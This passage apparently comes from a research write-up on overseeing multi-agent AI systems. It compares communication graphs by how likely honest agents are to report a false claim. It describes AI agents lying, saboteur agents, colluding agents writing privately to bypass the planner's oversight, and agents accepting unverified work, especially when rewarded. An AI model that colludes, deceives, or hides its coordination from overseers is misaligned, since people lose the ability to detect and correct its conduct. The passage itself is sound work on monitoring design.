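Sparse graphs do better on the coverage figures, but the agents themselves can also notice misconduct. Suppose a specialist sends a false claim to every agent it can reach, and each recipient has an independent 20 percent chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 74 percent in the complete graph, where six agents receive the claim, and 20 percent in the star, where only the planner receives it at first.

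This advantage depends on the misconduct reaching honest agents. In a complete graph, two specialists that want to collude can write to each other directly, with no witness. In a star without side channels, every message between them passes through the planner. Extra channels therefore expose a public lie to more agents, but they can also let colluding agents bypass the planner, the only other agent that would have seen their private agreement.

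Extra witnesses also don't help if they all miss the same lies, as copies of one model may. In *Who's the Mole?*, the accuracy of decentralised teams with one saboteur fell from 56 percent with three agents to 31 percent with six. The additional honest agents did not solve the problem, though larger teams might have struggled even without a saboteur.

Honest partners reduced rule-breaking somewhat in *Sticky Collusion*. When there was no reward, GPT-6-Luna agents accepted unverified work 88 percent of the time beside their old partner and 73 percent beside a newcomer that followed the rule. For Gemini, the rate fell from 100 to 56 percent. But when there was a reward, many of the newcomers began accepting unverified work themselves, so a witness that shares in the reward may soon join in.

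Giving each agent a direct channel to the overseer provides some of the benefit of a dense graph. In the seven-agent star, this adds seven channels, none of them between specialists. If the planner forwards the false claim to the other five specialists, the planner and those five can each report it directly to the overseer, and the chance of a report rises to 74 percent, the same as in the complete graph.
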